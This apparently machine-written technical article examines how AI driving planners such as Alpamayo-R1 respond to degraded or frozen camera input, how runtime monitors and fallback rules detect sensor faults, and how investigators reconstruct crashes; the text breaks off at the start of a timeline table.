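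Path error rose most in some of the most safety-critical scenes, by up to 0.36 m when the car had to stop for a signal and by up to 0.34 m when it was following another vehicle, although following had the lowest error on clean images. Six standard image filters, including several kinds of blurring, brought no statistically significant improvement.

### What a deviation of 5 metres means

A deviation of 21.8 m sounds as if the car had left the road, but *Lost in Fog* defines deviation in an unusual way. It treats the whole path as one long list of coordinates and calculates a single distance between the two lists:

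D = √(d₁² + d₂² + … + d₆₄²)

Here dᵢ is the distance between the two paths at the i-th of the 64 waypoints. If the paths are 1 m apart at every waypoint, D is 8 m. Dividing D by √64, which is 8, gives a typical distance per waypoint (the root mean square). The 21.8 m for changed reasons becomes 2.7 m, and the 4.1 m for unchanged reasons becomes 0.5 m.

The paper counts a case as unsafe when D exceeds 5 m, which is only about 0.6 m per waypoint. A small difference in speed is enough to reach that. If the degraded plan is faster by v throughout, the gap between the two paths grows by 0.1v every tenth of a second, up to 6.4v. The formula then gives D = 29.9v, with v in m/s and D in metres. D therefore reaches 5 m when v is 0.17 m/s (0.6 km/h), a change few drivers would notice or call dangerous.

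Under the heaviest noise, 70.6% of the paths exceeded the 5 m threshold. Exceeding it does not imply a multi-lane departure at highway speed, although *Lost in Fog* describes it as enough for one. D does not distinguish sideways movement from a change of speed. Even if a path with D = 5 m drifted only sideways, with the gap growing as the square of time, it would end about 1.4 m off, and a lane is roughly 3.5 m wide. Some paths may have left their lane, but the 5 m threshold can't identify them.

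Across the eight degradations, the paths moved by about 1.3 m per waypoint on average, but their average distance from the human driver's path grew by only 0.1 m. So in many cases, the model must have switched to a different path about as close to the human's as the original one.

### Chance in the choice of words

Alpamayo-R1's wording is partly random. *Lost in Fog* fixed the random seed and concluded that chance did not contribute to the changes in the model's stated reasons, but chance can still contribute when the seed is fixed.

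Suppose the next word has a 0.600 probability of being "keep" and a 0.400 probability of being "slow". The software draws a random number between 0 and 1 and picks "keep" if the number is below 0.600. The fixed seed makes it draw 0.599 every time, so it always picks "keep" on the clean image. If slight noise in the image lowers the probability of "keep" to 0.598, the same draw gives "slow". The later words depend on that choice, so the model gives the opposite reason even though the probabilities have barely changed.

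Changing the reason could change the path even if the decoder doesn't use the text. The software uses random numbers both to choose the words and to start the decoder. If it takes both from the same random sequence, a longer or shorter reason makes the decoder start from different numbers. Whether this happened depends on the code.

Chance could explain several of these results. The mildest noise changed 18% of the reasons but left the path error almost the same. Once the reason had changed, the severity of the noise made little difference. The deviation was about 23 m (2.7 × 8.6) under the heaviest noise, close to the average of 21.8 m for all degradations. A changed reason also came with a deviation of 2.7 m per waypoint, which is no more than the 3.23 m by which a new seed alone moved the path in Prasad and colleagues' three scenes.

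Chance cannot explain all the changes, because heavier noise changed more reasons and also raised the path error. To separate the effect of chance from that of noise, a tester could rerun the clean images with other seeds and measure how often the reason changes and how far the path moves. *Lost in Fog* reports no such rerun. The tester could also degrade each scene under many seeds and check whether "slow down" becomes less frequent overall.

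### The same model without written reasons

*Lost in Fog* also ran Alpamayo-R1 with its text limited to a single token, so that it had to plan without a complete reason. The path error rose from 2.01 m to 2.31 m on clean images, and from 2.06 m to 2.33 m when averaged over the clean images and all eight degradations. The error was lower with the full reason in every condition, and the difference was largest for lane changes, at 0.91 m.

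The comparison in *Lost in Fog* is the paper's best evidence that the text has an effect, but it doesn't show that the meaning of the text is responsible. NVIDIA fine-tuned the model to plan after a full sentence, so a single token leaves it in an unfamiliar state, which could itself increase the error. Manalu and colleagues found that deleting Alpamayo-R1's reason moved the path 0.22 m more than a paraphrase did, but replacing the reason with meaningless dots moved it only 0.03 m more. The missing tokens may therefore matter more than the missing explanation. Repeating the *Lost in Fog* comparison with dots would show whether the reasons themselves reduce the error.

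The full reasons did not make the model more resistant to the heaviest noise either. Compared with clean images, the path error rose by 0.22 m both with reasons (from 2.01 m to 2.23 m) and without them (from 2.31 m to 2.53 m). *Lost in Fog* reports that errors grow 15% more slowly with reasons, but it calculates this from the four noise levels, without the clean images.

Small differences between these figures deserve little weight. For noise of σ = 30 with reasons switched on, the paper reports an error of 2.07 m in the main experiment and 1.97 m in this one. This 0.10 m gap is larger than the measured effect of six of the eight degradations.

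### Using a changed reason as an alarm

*Lost in Fog* evaluates a simple alarm that goes off whenever the model's stated reason changes between the clean and degraded images. With the mildest noise, the alarm caught 78.7% of the cases above the 5 m threshold and went off in 4.1% of the others. With the heaviest noise, it caught 63.3% and went off in 27.1% of the others.

The alarm was right at least 79% of the time under every degradation, but this figure depends on how common unsafe cases are, and they were very common in these tests. Even with the mildest noise, 18.8% of the cases were above the threshold. Truly dangerous plans should be much rarer on the road, so the alarm would probably be right less often there.

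Suppose that one case in 1,000 is unsafe and that the alarm keeps the rates it had with mild noise. Among 100,000 cases, 100 are unsafe, and the alarm catches about 79 of them. The other 99,900 are safe, but 4.1% of them, about 4,096, also set it off. The share of alarms that are right is

79 / (79 + 4,096) ≈ 1.9%

or about one in 53. If the car slowed down for every alarm, it would nearly always do so for nothing, and other drivers might run into it. The estimate also assumes that the alarm works as well for dangerous plans as for plans that cross the 5 m threshold, which nobody has tested.

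A more basic obstacle is that the alarm compares a degraded image with a clean image of the same moment, which a car with a dirty camera doesn't have. *Lost in Fog* acknowledges this and suggests either comparing the reasons from one moment to the next or training a small network to estimate from the reason alone how far the path has moved, but it tested neither substitute.

*Drive the Thoughts* (2026) examines another check that needs no clean image, comparing the model's stated reason with its planned trajectory while the car is driving. This could catch a model that writes "stop" while planning to accelerate, but not one whose reason and trajectory are wrong in the same way.

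Researchers are also trying to train models to give more faithful reasons. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026) trained a planner on about 100,000 scenes with a reward that combined path accuracy, text format and a faithfulness score from a separate critic model. It compared this with other rewards, including one that tests a reason by replacing it with others. That test is closer to what an investigator needs because it checks whether the path depends on the text. The evaluation relied on the language model Gemini to judge faithfulness, so Manalu and colleagues' edits would be worth repeating on the trained planner.

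Comparing reasons over time would work worst for a frozen camera. In the car-following example, the model would probably keep writing that it is following at a safe distance. That reason would also be consistent with a path at constant speed, so neither check would raise an alarm.

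## Detecting sensor trouble while the car is driving

If developers cannot predict what a planner will do with a faulty sensor, they can try to keep it from driving with one. A runtime monitor watches the driving system and raises an alarm when the system's output may be unsafe. The car then switches to a fallback that engineers have designed and tested beforehand, such as slowing down, stopping or handing over to a person. The monitor has to be quick, though it doesn't have to explain the planner. In the frozen-camera example, the follower had to start braking within 2.6 s, so a monitor that takes 2 s to detect the freeze leaves 0.6 s to switch to the fallback and start braking.

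Monitors examine different things and therefore detect different faults. The table gives tendencies that follow from how each kind works, not measured detection rates.

| Kind of monitor | Usually detects | Usually misses |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor self-diagnosis | Missing data, old time stamps, electrical failures | Misalignment, false data, a frozen image with new time stamps |
| Cross-check between sensors | Misalignment, false data from one sensor | Faults outside the area that both sensors cover |
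| Distance from training data | Black, very noisy or heavily blocked images | A sharp frozen image, slight misalignment, plausible false objects |
| Uncertainty estimate | Faults that make several networks disagree | Faults that lead all of them to the same mistake |
| Heat-map monitor | Fog, rain and snow, in simulation | Probably a sharp frozen image |

### Checks on a single sensor

Most sensors check their own voltage and temperature, and the software that reads the sensors checks time stamps and frame numbers. At ten frames a second, a program that raises an alarm after three missing frames does so in 0.3 s. Self-diagnosis can't detect a misaligned lidar, though.

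A frozen but sharp image is hard to detect if the software re-sends it with new time stamps. It will pass any check that examines one frame at a time, so the monitor has to compare successive frames. A working camera adds a little random noise to every frame, so two successive frames are almost never identical, even when the car is standing still. An exact repeat therefore points to a freeze. This test takes very little computation, but it fails if the software replays the last few frames in a loop or slightly changes the brightness of each copy.

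A more robust test uses the car's speed. Suppose the camera is 1.5 m above a flat road and has a focal length of 1,000 pixels. A road marking d metres ahead appears 1,500/d pixels below the horizon, which is 150 pixels at 10 m. At 15 m/s, the car moves 1.5 m between frames, so the marking should be 8.5 m away and 176 pixels below the horizon in the next frame. If it stays at 150 pixels while the measured wheel speed is 15 m/s, either the image or the wheel speed is wrong. The test works within a few frames on a road with visible texture, but it doesn't work at a red light, where a working camera's image of the road stays still too.

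### Comparing sensors with each other

Suppose the follower also has a lidar, and its software raises an alarm when the camera and lidar distances differ by more than 3 m. Once the leader brakes at 4 m/s², the real gap shrinks by 2t² metres in t seconds, so the difference passes 3 m after 1.2 s. That leaves 1.4 s of the available 2.6 s. But if the camera had frozen a minute earlier, while the cars were driving at a constant distance, the two distances would have matched for the whole minute, whereas the speed test would have detected the freeze at once. Comparing the distances reveals a freeze only after the scene changes, which may be just when the planner needs a current picture.

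Cross-checks between sensors are the main defence against misalignment, but they miss errors smaller than their tolerance. If a lidar is turned by 1°, a check with a 1 m tolerance misses the error for a car 30 m ahead but detects it for one 100 m ahead, where the error reaches 1.7 m. A check between two sensors also can't show which one is wrong, but adding a third sensor can, provided it doesn't have the same fault.

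The software can give a suspect sensor less weight instead of switching it off. Kuhn (2022), in *Failure Prediction for Autonomous Systems*, trained a separate model for each sensor to estimate how likely that sensor's data were to give a correct result, and weighted the sensors by these estimates. This improved an object detection network by 4.6%.

### Distance from the training data

An out-of-distribution detector measures how much an input differs from the training data. One common design is an autoencoder, a network that compresses each image to a few numbers and then rebuilds it. After training on normal driving, it rebuilds normal images well and strange ones badly, so the rebuilding error can serve as an alarm score. A black or muddy image should score high. If the camera freezes on a sharp image, however, that image keeps the same low score it had when it was new, so the score doesn't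 reveal the fault.

The detector's inputs therefore matter as much as its distance measure. If it received several frames together with the ego status, it could flag a frozen image, because healthy recordings do not contain motionless images while the car is driving at 15 m/s.

An unusual input isn't always dangerous. A carnival float may be unlike anything in the training data, yet the planner may stop for it without difficulty. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) describes detecting unusual inputs as only one part of monitoring, and notes that different alerts may require different actions. It also recommends detectors that find gradual shifts as well as single odd inputs. For example, if a lens gets slightly dirtier every day, no single frame stands out, but the detector's average score rises over weeks. Most of this work remains to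 be done for vision-language-action models. *Rethinking Language's Role in Efficient VLA for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) reports that suitable methods exist but are entirely absent from current evaluations of these models for driving.

### Disagreement as a sign of uncertainty

Developers can also train several planners, or draw several plans from one planner with some randomness, and measure how much the plans differ. In the two-sensor example, the five braking rules agree while both sensors work, but their outputs have a standard deviation of 0.45 when the camera is dead and an obstacle is ahead. An alarm set at 0.2 would go off, even though none of the five networks had received data from a dead camera.

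The method fails when the networks have all learned the same rule, which is a real danger because networks trained on the same recordings can pick up the same shortcuts. For example, five networks that had learned the camera-only rule would agree not to brake. A sharp frozen image is again hard to detect, since five planners that rely on the camera would probably all plan to follow a leader 30 m ahead.

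### ThirdEye, a monitor that reads heat maps

In 2022, Stocco, Nunes and colleagues, in *ThirdEye*, turned the heat maps that engineers use to explain a network into an alarm. Their idea was that an unusual map indicates an unusual situation. The system works in four steps:

1. It makes 20 noisy copies of the camera image, computes a gradient map for each and averages them.
2. It reduces the averaged map to one number. They tried the map's average brightness, its average change since the previous map, and the error of an autoencoder trained on maps from normal driving.
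3. It takes the highest or the average score in a short window of time.
4. It compares the result with a threshold and raises an alarm if the result is higher.

Stocco and colleagues fitted a gamma distribution, a smooth curve for positive numbers, to scores from normal sunny driving. They set the threshold at its 95th percentile, so about 5% of normal windows should cause a false alarm.

ThirdEye was tested in a simulator on DAVE-2, the camera-to-steering network from Bojarski and colleagues. The car failed 349 times in 71 laps. Deliberate defects in the network or its training caused about two-thirds of the failures, and bad weather or darkness caused the rest. The only baseline was SelfOracle, an autoencoder that examines the camera images themselves. The table gives averages over the three sets of tests, using the highest score in each window.

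| Monitor | Failures caught 1 s ahead | Failures caught 3 s ahead | Warnings that were right, 3 s ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| ThirdEye, change between maps | 100% | 98% | 44% |
| ThirdEye, autoencoder on maps | 95% | 96% | 44% |
| ThirdEye, average brightness | 94% | 88% | 54% |
| SelfOracle | 96% | 75% | 27% |

A three-second warning is useful because it gives the simulated car enough room to stop. The car drove at 30 mph (13.4 m/s) and would need 15 m to stop if it braked at 6 m/s². It travels 40 m in 3 s but only 13 m in 1 s, so a one-second warning would be too short.

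However, the best version caught nearly as many failures 3 s ahead as 1 s ahead, which suggests that it was often detecting a bad situation rather than an approaching failure. An alarm that stays on for a whole snowy lap counts as predicting every failure in that lap, whatever the warning time. Stocco and colleagues give a similar explanation for the defective networks, whose uncertainty was high throughout. An alarm like this is a good reason not to set out in snow, but it is little help in deciding when to brake.

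Stocco and colleagues preferred heat maps to uncertainty estimates partly because they considered uncertainty estimates too slow and because many require changes to the network. The speed reason is weaker because computing 20 gradient maps takes about as long as computing 60 plans, while an ensemble of five networks computes only five plans.

None of the tests included a dead, blocked or frozen camera. ThirdEye would probably miss a freeze, because a normal picture still produces a normal map when frozen, the maps would barely change between frames, and the alarm responds only to high scores. Adding a lower limit on the scores might fix this, but comparing the images directly would be simpler.

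Kuhn's monitor, from the same year, learned from failures instead of normal driving. He trained it on recorded situations in which a human had to take over, using camera images, the car's motion and its planned trajectories. It predicted over 86% of the failures seven seconds ahead, with a false positive rate below 15%. A monitor trained this way depends on which failures have been recorded, and few of those may involve a frozen camera.

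### Monitors for current end-to-end planners

More recent monitors use features that the planner has already computed. *Structured Representation Probing for Risk Anticipation in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Liang, Lou and colleagues, 2026) adds one to UniAD, VAD and DriveTransformer without changing the planners. The monitor takes their internal features for other road users, the car itself and the map, and gives each feature vector a risk score. It then combines the scores, giving the highest ones more weight so that one dangerous cyclist still raises the result when nine other objects are harmless. If one of ten scores is 5 and the rest are 0, the combined score is 2.8, while the average is 0.5.

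Liang and colleagues trained the monitor to recognize the last 2 s before a collision, a missed red light or stop sign, or a departure from the route. They tested it on Bench2Drive routes held out from training. For DriveTransformer, the table compares it with a monitor that checks whether successive plans and controls are consistent. The last row gives the chance that a random moment shortly before a failure scores higher than a random safe moment.

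| Measure | Feature monitor | Plan-consistency monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Failures caught | 49.7% | 50.5% |
| Failures missed | 50.3% | 49.5% |
| Average warning, counting misses as 0 s | 0.70 s | 0.63 s |
| False alarms, share of safe frames | At most 5% | At most 5% |
| Chance of ranking two moments correctly | 0.833 | 0.715 |

The feature monitor distinguishes risky moments better than the simpler monitor, but both miss half of the failures. Its warnings come about 1.4 s ahead on average (0.70/0.497). A false alarm rate of 5% can mean three minutes of alarm in an hour of safe driving. Liang and colleagues chose the alarm threshold for these figures on the same routes they used for the evaluation, which a developer can't do for roads the car has yet to drive.

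*RESCUE* (2026) tested monitors for robots controlled by vision-language-action models. One monitor, with a threshold meant to give 5% false alarms, gave 26.5% in the test. In one comparison, each monitor raised its alarm too late to rescue the task in more than half of the episodes where the timing could be compared.

A monitor that reads the planner's features can also miss what the planner misses. *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) gives two examples with UniAD. In one, UniAD detected a road user approaching from the side but still planned to drive straight on, and the monitor correctly predicted a collision. In the other, UniAD did not detect a bus ahead, and the monitor failed to predict the collision. Such a monitor could help with the weakness that Cercola and colleagues found in Alpamayo-1.5, where the network represents an obstacle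 but plans a path into it. It would help much less when a sensor fault has removed the obstacle from the network's input.

*AutoAgent0* (2026) avoids part of this problem with a separate detection module, which also compares camera and lidar data. Fixed rules check every planned trajectory against the detected scene. If no trajectory passes, a language model selects a manoeuvre such as braking, reversing or going around an obstacle, and the rules check that as well. In simulated tests with unusual obstacles, this almost eliminated collisions with pedestrians and animals, but the developers had trained extra detectors for pedestrians and static obstacles for this benchmark. If the detection module and the driving model receive the same frozen camera image, only the lidar or another sensor can reveal the fault.

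### A racing car with a written rule

All of these monitors leave the choice of action to another part of the car. An automated racing car from Nanyang Technological University, described in *Toward the Cognitive-Physical Limits of Embodied Intelligence* (Shan, Lou and colleagues, 2026), has an explicit rule for making that choice. The car reaches about 256 km/h, and its safety layer monitors the sensors used to estimate its position and motion. An inertial sensor measures acceleration and rotation. The car gets its position from satellite navigation or by matching lidar scans to a map, and its speed from the wheels and an extra velocity sensor.

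| Inertial data | Position from satellite or lidar | Wheel speed | Extra velocity sensor | Mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Available | Available | Available | Available | Normal |
| Available | Available | Available | Lost | Reduced speed |
| Lost | Any | Any | Any | Emergency stop |
| Any | Lost | Any | Any | Emergency stop |
| Any | Any | Lost | Any | Emergency stop |

Each of the five data sources can be available or lost, which gives 2⁵ = 32 combinations. The car drives normally in 3 of them, slows down in 3 and stops in 26. Anyone can work this out without starting the car. With an end-to-end planner, an engineer would need to test all 32 combinations in many scenes.

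People can also find mistakes in a rule by reading it. In the published formula, the conditions for normal and reduced driving don't mention wheel speed, so if only wheel speed is lost, the conditions for stopping and for normal driving are both true. This is easy to correct because Shan and colleagues make clear in the text that the car must not continue normally. The table also shows that if only satellite navigation is lost, the car may continue at full speed with no backup for its lidar position. Engineers can debate before the race whether that is wise.

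Two further checks detect wrong data rather than missing data. One compares the extra velocity sensor with the wheels and with the car's estimated speed. The other compares each measurement with the value the estimate predicts. Both trigger only when the difference is large for a certain share of a short period, so a single bad reading does not stop the car. When the checks call for different modes, the car uses the most cautious one.

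The car slows down if the extra velocity sensor is dead but stops if the sensor's data are badly wrong. This is reasonable because software can leave out a missing value, but a wrong one can corrupt the estimate of the car's motion.

### What the rule does not cover

The table depends on knowing which data are lost. If a frozen lidar scan arrives with a new time stamp, the lidar is still classed as available. The consistency checks may detect the frozen scan as the car moves on, but they cover only position and motion. If a faulty filter in the lidar deleted the returns from the car in front but kept those from the track walls, the position estimated from the lidar would still be right and every check would pass. The car would remain in normal mode with an opponent missing from its lidar data.

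The rule also doesn't establish that the reduced mode is safe. Shan and colleagues specify lower speeds and more cautious limits but leave the thresholds to be set for each vehicle. They report validating planning, overtaking, recovery from a spin and driving on other circuits, but not the safety layer. On the road, if the same neural planner keeps driving in reduced mode, its response to the missing sensor is still unpredictable, even at a lower speed. Developers would have to test that mode with fault injection, or hand control to a simpler planner that never uses the failed sensor.

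They can at least calculate an upper limit for the speed. Suppose the remaining sensors reliably detect obstacles up to 60 m ahead, the car takes 0.5 s to react, and it brakes at 6 m/s². To stop for a stationary obstacle, its speed v must satisfy

0.5v + v²/(2 × 6) ≤ 60

which gives v ≤ 24 m/s, or about 86 km/h. If fog cuts the range to 30 m, the limit drops to about 16 m/s.

### Stopping can be the dangerous choice

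Making an emergency stop whenever there is serious doubt about the sensors carries its own risk. The racing car brakes hard and keeps its heading as far as possible, which is sensible on a straight but may take it off the track in a bend. On a motorway, the stopped car may be hit from behind. A driver at 120 km/h who reacts in 1.5 s and brakes at 6 m/s² needs about 143 m to stop. If a lorry hides the stopped car until the driver is 100 m away, the driver hits it at about 80 km/h.

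Whether to stop depends on three quantities. Let p be the probability that the alarm is right, a the probability of a crash if the car drives on with the fault, and s the probability of a crash caused by stopping. If driving on without a fault is comparatively safe and the crashes are equally severe, stopping is better when

p × a > s

In an invented example, s is 1 in 1,000 in a fast lane. If driving on with a frozen front camera has a crash risk of 1 in 20, the car should stop as soon as p, the chance that the alarm is right, exceeds 2%. If the fault is in a side camera whose view the lidar also covers, the risk of driving on might be 1 in 5,000, so stopping would be the worse choice even if the fault were certain. On a quiet street, where s might be 1 in 100,000, stopping for the same side camera fault would make sense once p exceeded 5%.

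Developers therefore need good estimates of a and s for each fault and type of road, and they get a from fault injection. A low false alarm rate cannot replace these estimates. In *RESCUE*, one monitor measured the disagreement between actions sampled from π0.5 and gave only 2.3% false alarms, yet acting on its alarms still did more harm than good by the paper's estimate. *Drive the Thoughts* leaves open whether driving would be safer if alarms based on mismatches between a driving model's written reasons and its path triggered a fallback.

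Besides stopping in its lane or carrying on, the car can usually slow down, leave at the next exit or pull onto the hard shoulder. Pulling over to the right is a poor fallback when the right-hand camera has failed, because the car needs to see in that direction. *AutoAgent0* has a similar limit. In some cases where it avoided a collision, the car ended up at a standstill because it found no permitted way to continue. Handing over to a person needs the most time, because the driver has to look up and understand the situation before acting. Kuhn's seven seconds might be enough, but the 1.4 s from Liang and colleagues' monitor would leave time for little more than automatic braking.

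## Reconstructing a failure and judging the evidence

When neither a monitor nor a fallback prevents a crash, an investigator must work backwards from the damage. In the frozen-camera example, she would start with two damaged cars and a driving system that had reported no fault. Whether she can explain the crash depends largely on which records survive.

### Working backwards from a crash

An investigator first secures the data, before the car or its manufacturer overwrites them. After a Tesla hit a parked police car in California on 13 October 2026, the driver told investigators that he had been asleep with the self-driving system on. Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* notes that his statement was the main evidence for this, and that the car's logs could show what the system was doing.

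To reconstruct a neural planner's failure, the investigator needs the original sensor frames with their time stamps to check for repeated images. She also needs the exact software version, including the network's parameters, since an update may replace the planner overnight. Finally, she needs the ego status, planned trajectories, random seeds and alerts.

NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter from the US road safety regulator to Tesla, provides a practical checklist. For each crash, NHTSA asks for the software and firmware versions, the type and timing of alerts, the speed at impact, video, drawings of the planned path, the event data recorder file, and logs of messages between the car's control units. The checklist doesn't mention the network's parameters or activations. An outsider with these records could establish what the car did and when it warned the driver,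 but could not rerun the planner.

Once she has the software, the investigator replays the recorded data and checks that the planner produces the same path as in the log. If it doesn't, the replay is missing something, such as a random seed or the delay of a late frame, and doesn't reproduce the original event. If the paths match, she traces the data through the car to find the first stage where they are wrong. In the frozen-camera crash, she might find identical frames from the camera, a car detected at a constant 30 m, a plan to hold speed, and a controller that followed the plan. She should also check which component issued each command, because a backup system may have overruled the planner, as it did in the cyclist case.

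The first stage to go wrong may not have caused the crash. This planner might have held its speed even with a working camera. To find out, the investigator replaces the frozen frames with the images a working camera would have delivered and changes nothing else. The car's path may now differ from the recorded one, so she must run this test in a closed-loop simulation of the scene. She then restores the frozen frames and changes the next suspected cause. She repeats each test with several random seeds.

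Her report should also list what she could not determine. If the car stops in time in nearly every run with repaired images, she can name the freeze as a cause. She still doesn't know which internal rule the planner followed, or how it would have responded to mud on the same lens.

### What counts as a cause

Changing one thing at a time can miss a cause. The usual "but-for" test is whether the crash would have happened without a particular fault. *Explaining Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Actual Causality* (Elimelech, Yaacov and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the test's weakness with two arsonists who each drop a lit match in a forest. If either match alone is enough to start the fire, the forest would have burned without the other, so the test identifies neither arsonist as a cause.

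Actual causality, a theory for explaining single past events, avoids this result. Roughly, something is a cause if changing it would have prevented the outcome under stated conditions. Under the condition that the second match never fell, the forest burns only if the first match falls, so the first match counts as a cause.

Two sensors can behave like the two matches. Suppose the camera and the lidar both miss an obstacle, so c = l = 0, and the car hits it. The table shows what happens when an investigator repairs the data and reruns the scene.

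| Braking rule | Camera repaired | Lidar repaired | Both repaired | Responsibility of each fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| max(c, l) | Brakes | Brakes | Brakes | 1 |
| min(c, l) | Crashes | Crashes | Brakes | 1/2 |

Under the min rule, repairing either sensor alone doesn't change the outcome, so an investigator who repaired one at a time would rule out both faults. But the camera fault is an actual cause, because once the lidar works, the camera's output determines whether the car brakes. The last column gives each fault's degree of responsibility, which is 1 divided by the number of repairs in the smallest set that includes the repair of that fault, changes the outcome and contains no unnecessary repair. An investigator should therefore test pairs of faults before ruling any of them out.

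### The King's College London search

Elimelech and colleagues turned this theory into a search algorithm and tested it on a simulated car that uses lidar and a neural controller to drive a track with round obstacles. For each crash, the algorithm looks for a sufficient explanation, the smallest set of obstacles that still produces the same crash when all the others are removed.

An explanation can include only obstacles that the lidar observed before the crash. A rerun counts as reproducing the crash only if the car hits the same obstacle. Otherwise, the algorithm might remove one obstacle, find that the car hits another farther on, and treat that as the original crash.

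With n observed obstacles, there are 2ⁿ possible sets, and each needs a simulation. The guided version of the search tries promising sets first:

1. It removes random groups of obstacles in 100 to 300 runs and notes which removals change the crash.
2. It uses those results to estimate each obstacle's responsibility.
3. It reruns the scene with only the most responsible obstacle, then with the top two, and so on, until the original crash returns.
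4. As an option, it tries every smaller set within that group and keeps the smallest one that still produces the crash.

The table gives the median number of simulation runs for 32 crashes, eight at each level of clutter, with 200 random runs in the first step.

| Obstacles on the track | Every set tried | Guided, without step 4 | Guided, with step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 64 | 205 | 237 |
| 9 | 192 | 206 | 342 |
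| 12 | 1,024 | 207 | 335 |
| 15 | 1,152 | 207 | 399 |

With step 4, the guided search found explanations as short as those from the exhaustive search, with a median of two to three obstacles. It needed about a third as many runs as the exhaustive search on the most cluttered tracks, but nearly four times as many on the simplest. The Brighter Side of News' *Why do self-driving cars crash?* reports savings of "orders of magnitude", which goes beyond these results. Even the quickest version, with 100 random runs and no step 4, needed about a tenth of the exhaustive search's runs at 15 obstacles, and its explanations were three times as long.

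An engineer can use a sufficient explanation to reproduce a crash, but not to work out what would have prevented it. If obstacles A and B are enough to cause the crash, removing A from the full scene may not prevent it, because obstacle C may have the same effect. *Sufficient and Necessary Causal Explanations for the Analysis of Autonomous Systems* (2026) presents a search for necessary explanations, which are minimal sets of obstacles whose removal changes the outcome. If such a set exists, the search will find one even when its estimates of responsibility are poor.

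Both searches remove obstacles, but an investigator could use the same procedure to repair sensor faults. Five candidate faults have only 32 combinations, so she could try them all. The King's study assumes that the car always does the same thing in the same scene. If the planner uses random numbers, she would have to run each combination several times.

### Detecting a car and hitting it anyway

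In October 2026, *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving* (Seyam, Wiederer et al., 2026) found that when the planner DiffusionDrive collided with another vehicle, it had rarely failed to detect it. The planner was tested in NeuroNCAP, a closed-loop simulator with photorealistic images in which another vehicle is stationary in the car's path, approaches head-on or comes from the side.

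The other vehicle counted as detected if the planner's own list of objects included it at least half of the time (a recall of at least 0.5) while it was between 5 and 35 m away. The table gives the percentage of runs with each result.

| Scenario | Detected, crashed | Detected, no crash | Missed, crashed | Missed, no crash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stationary | 6.8 | 82.9 | 0.0 | 10.2 |
| Head-on | 52.5 | 41.7 | 4.5 | 1.2 |
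| Side | 50.0 | 50.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| All runs | 27.8 | 65.3 | 1.2 | 5.7 |

DiffusionDrive crashed in 29.0% of the runs, and it had detected the other vehicle in 95.9% of those collisions (27.8% of all runs). For a second planner, SparseDrive, the share of collisions was 95.8%.

A threshold of 0.5 is lenient, since a planner could pass it and still stop detecting the vehicle just before impact. But recall was higher at close range, averaging 0.91 within 15 m. With a threshold of 0.7, DiffusionDrive had still detected the vehicle in 89.3% of its collisions.

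The 95.9% does not mean that missing a vehicle is harmless. Misses were too rare to account for many of the crashes. DiffusionDrive detected the other vehicle in 93.1% of all runs, so about that share of crashes would involve a detected vehicle even if detection made no difference. In the head-on scenario, it crashed in 79% of the runs where it missed the other vehicle, compared with 56% when it detected the vehicle.

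Retraining only the planner gives better evidence that planning was at fault. Seyam and colleagues did this for each network, using 50 dangerous scenes designed to exploit that planner's weaknesses, and left perception unchanged. DiffusionDrive's collision rate, using the benchmark's weighting, fell from 37.5% to 19.2%. The retrained planner could hardly have avoided so many collisions if perception had not been supplying the information it needed. Cercola and colleagues reached a similar diagnosis for Alpamayo-1.5, whose features encoded the obstacles it hit.

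Failed perception is therefore often the wrong first guess when the sensors are healthy. The study had no injected sensor faults, and the simulator rendered images like those from working cameras. Its result doesn't apply to a car with mud on the lens or low sun in the camera, where failed detection is a much more likely explanation.

### Tesla's cameras in glare, fog and dust

NHTSA is investigating crashes of this second kind. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) is a driver-assistance system that requires human supervision and observes the road only with cameras. In October 2024, NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation of FSD crashes in reduced visibility. On 18 March 2026, it upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, a deeper investigation that can lead to a recall. NHTSA (2026) estimates that the analysis covers 3,203,754 vehicles. The investigation was still open in October 2026, according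 to Digital Trends, and NHTSA had announced neither a final finding of a defect nor a recall.

NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) summarizes the evidence from the first stage, which identified nine crashes, one of them fatal. Tesla had introduced software to detect degraded camera performance when it began dropping radar in mid-2021. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, FSD did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or did not alert the driver until immediately before the crash. Tesla's responses revealed further crashes in similar conditions, in each of which FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. These were in practice silent faults, because the driver got no useful warning.

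Tesla began developing an update to the detection software on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash, which had happened the previous November. Tesla concluded from its own analysis that the update "may have affected" three of the nine crashes, which is weaker than showing that it would have prevented them. Tesla could replay the recorded video through the new software and measure how much earlier the alarm goes off, but it would remain uncertain whether the driver would have looked up and braked in time.

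In its July 2026 letter, NHTSA asks Tesla for the measurements needed for such a judgement. Tesla must report how long the software takes to recognize fog or glare after it first comes into view, and the time from recognition to the alert and the handover. NHTSA also wants the numbers of correct, false and missed detections, the alarm thresholds, and the reasons for a 2024 change that turned the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. Tesla's answers were due on 12 August 2026.

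Tesla said that limits in its internal data and labelling prevented it from identifying crashes uniformly, and NHTSA believes this may have led to under-reporting. The nine crashes may also have involved different software designs, since the fatal one happened before Tesla moved to a single network in 2024.

People outside NHTSA and Tesla have even less evidence. Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, found the three crashes in federal filings but noted that redactions limit what the public can learn. A filing that reports FSD as engaged does not establish that FSD caused the crash.

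### How investigators reconstructed the Cruise pull-over

The 2023 crash involving Cruise, then General Motors' robotaxi company, is much better documented. On the night of 2 October in San Francisco, a human-driven Nissan struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car in the next lane. The Cruise car hit her and stopped, then pulled over with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet (6 m). She survived with severe injuries.

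Cruise hired the engineering firm Exponent to find the root cause. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) assembles Exponent's findings into a timeline, part of which is below. The last column gives the kind of data supporting each event.

| Time from impact | Event | Kind of data |
|---|---|---|
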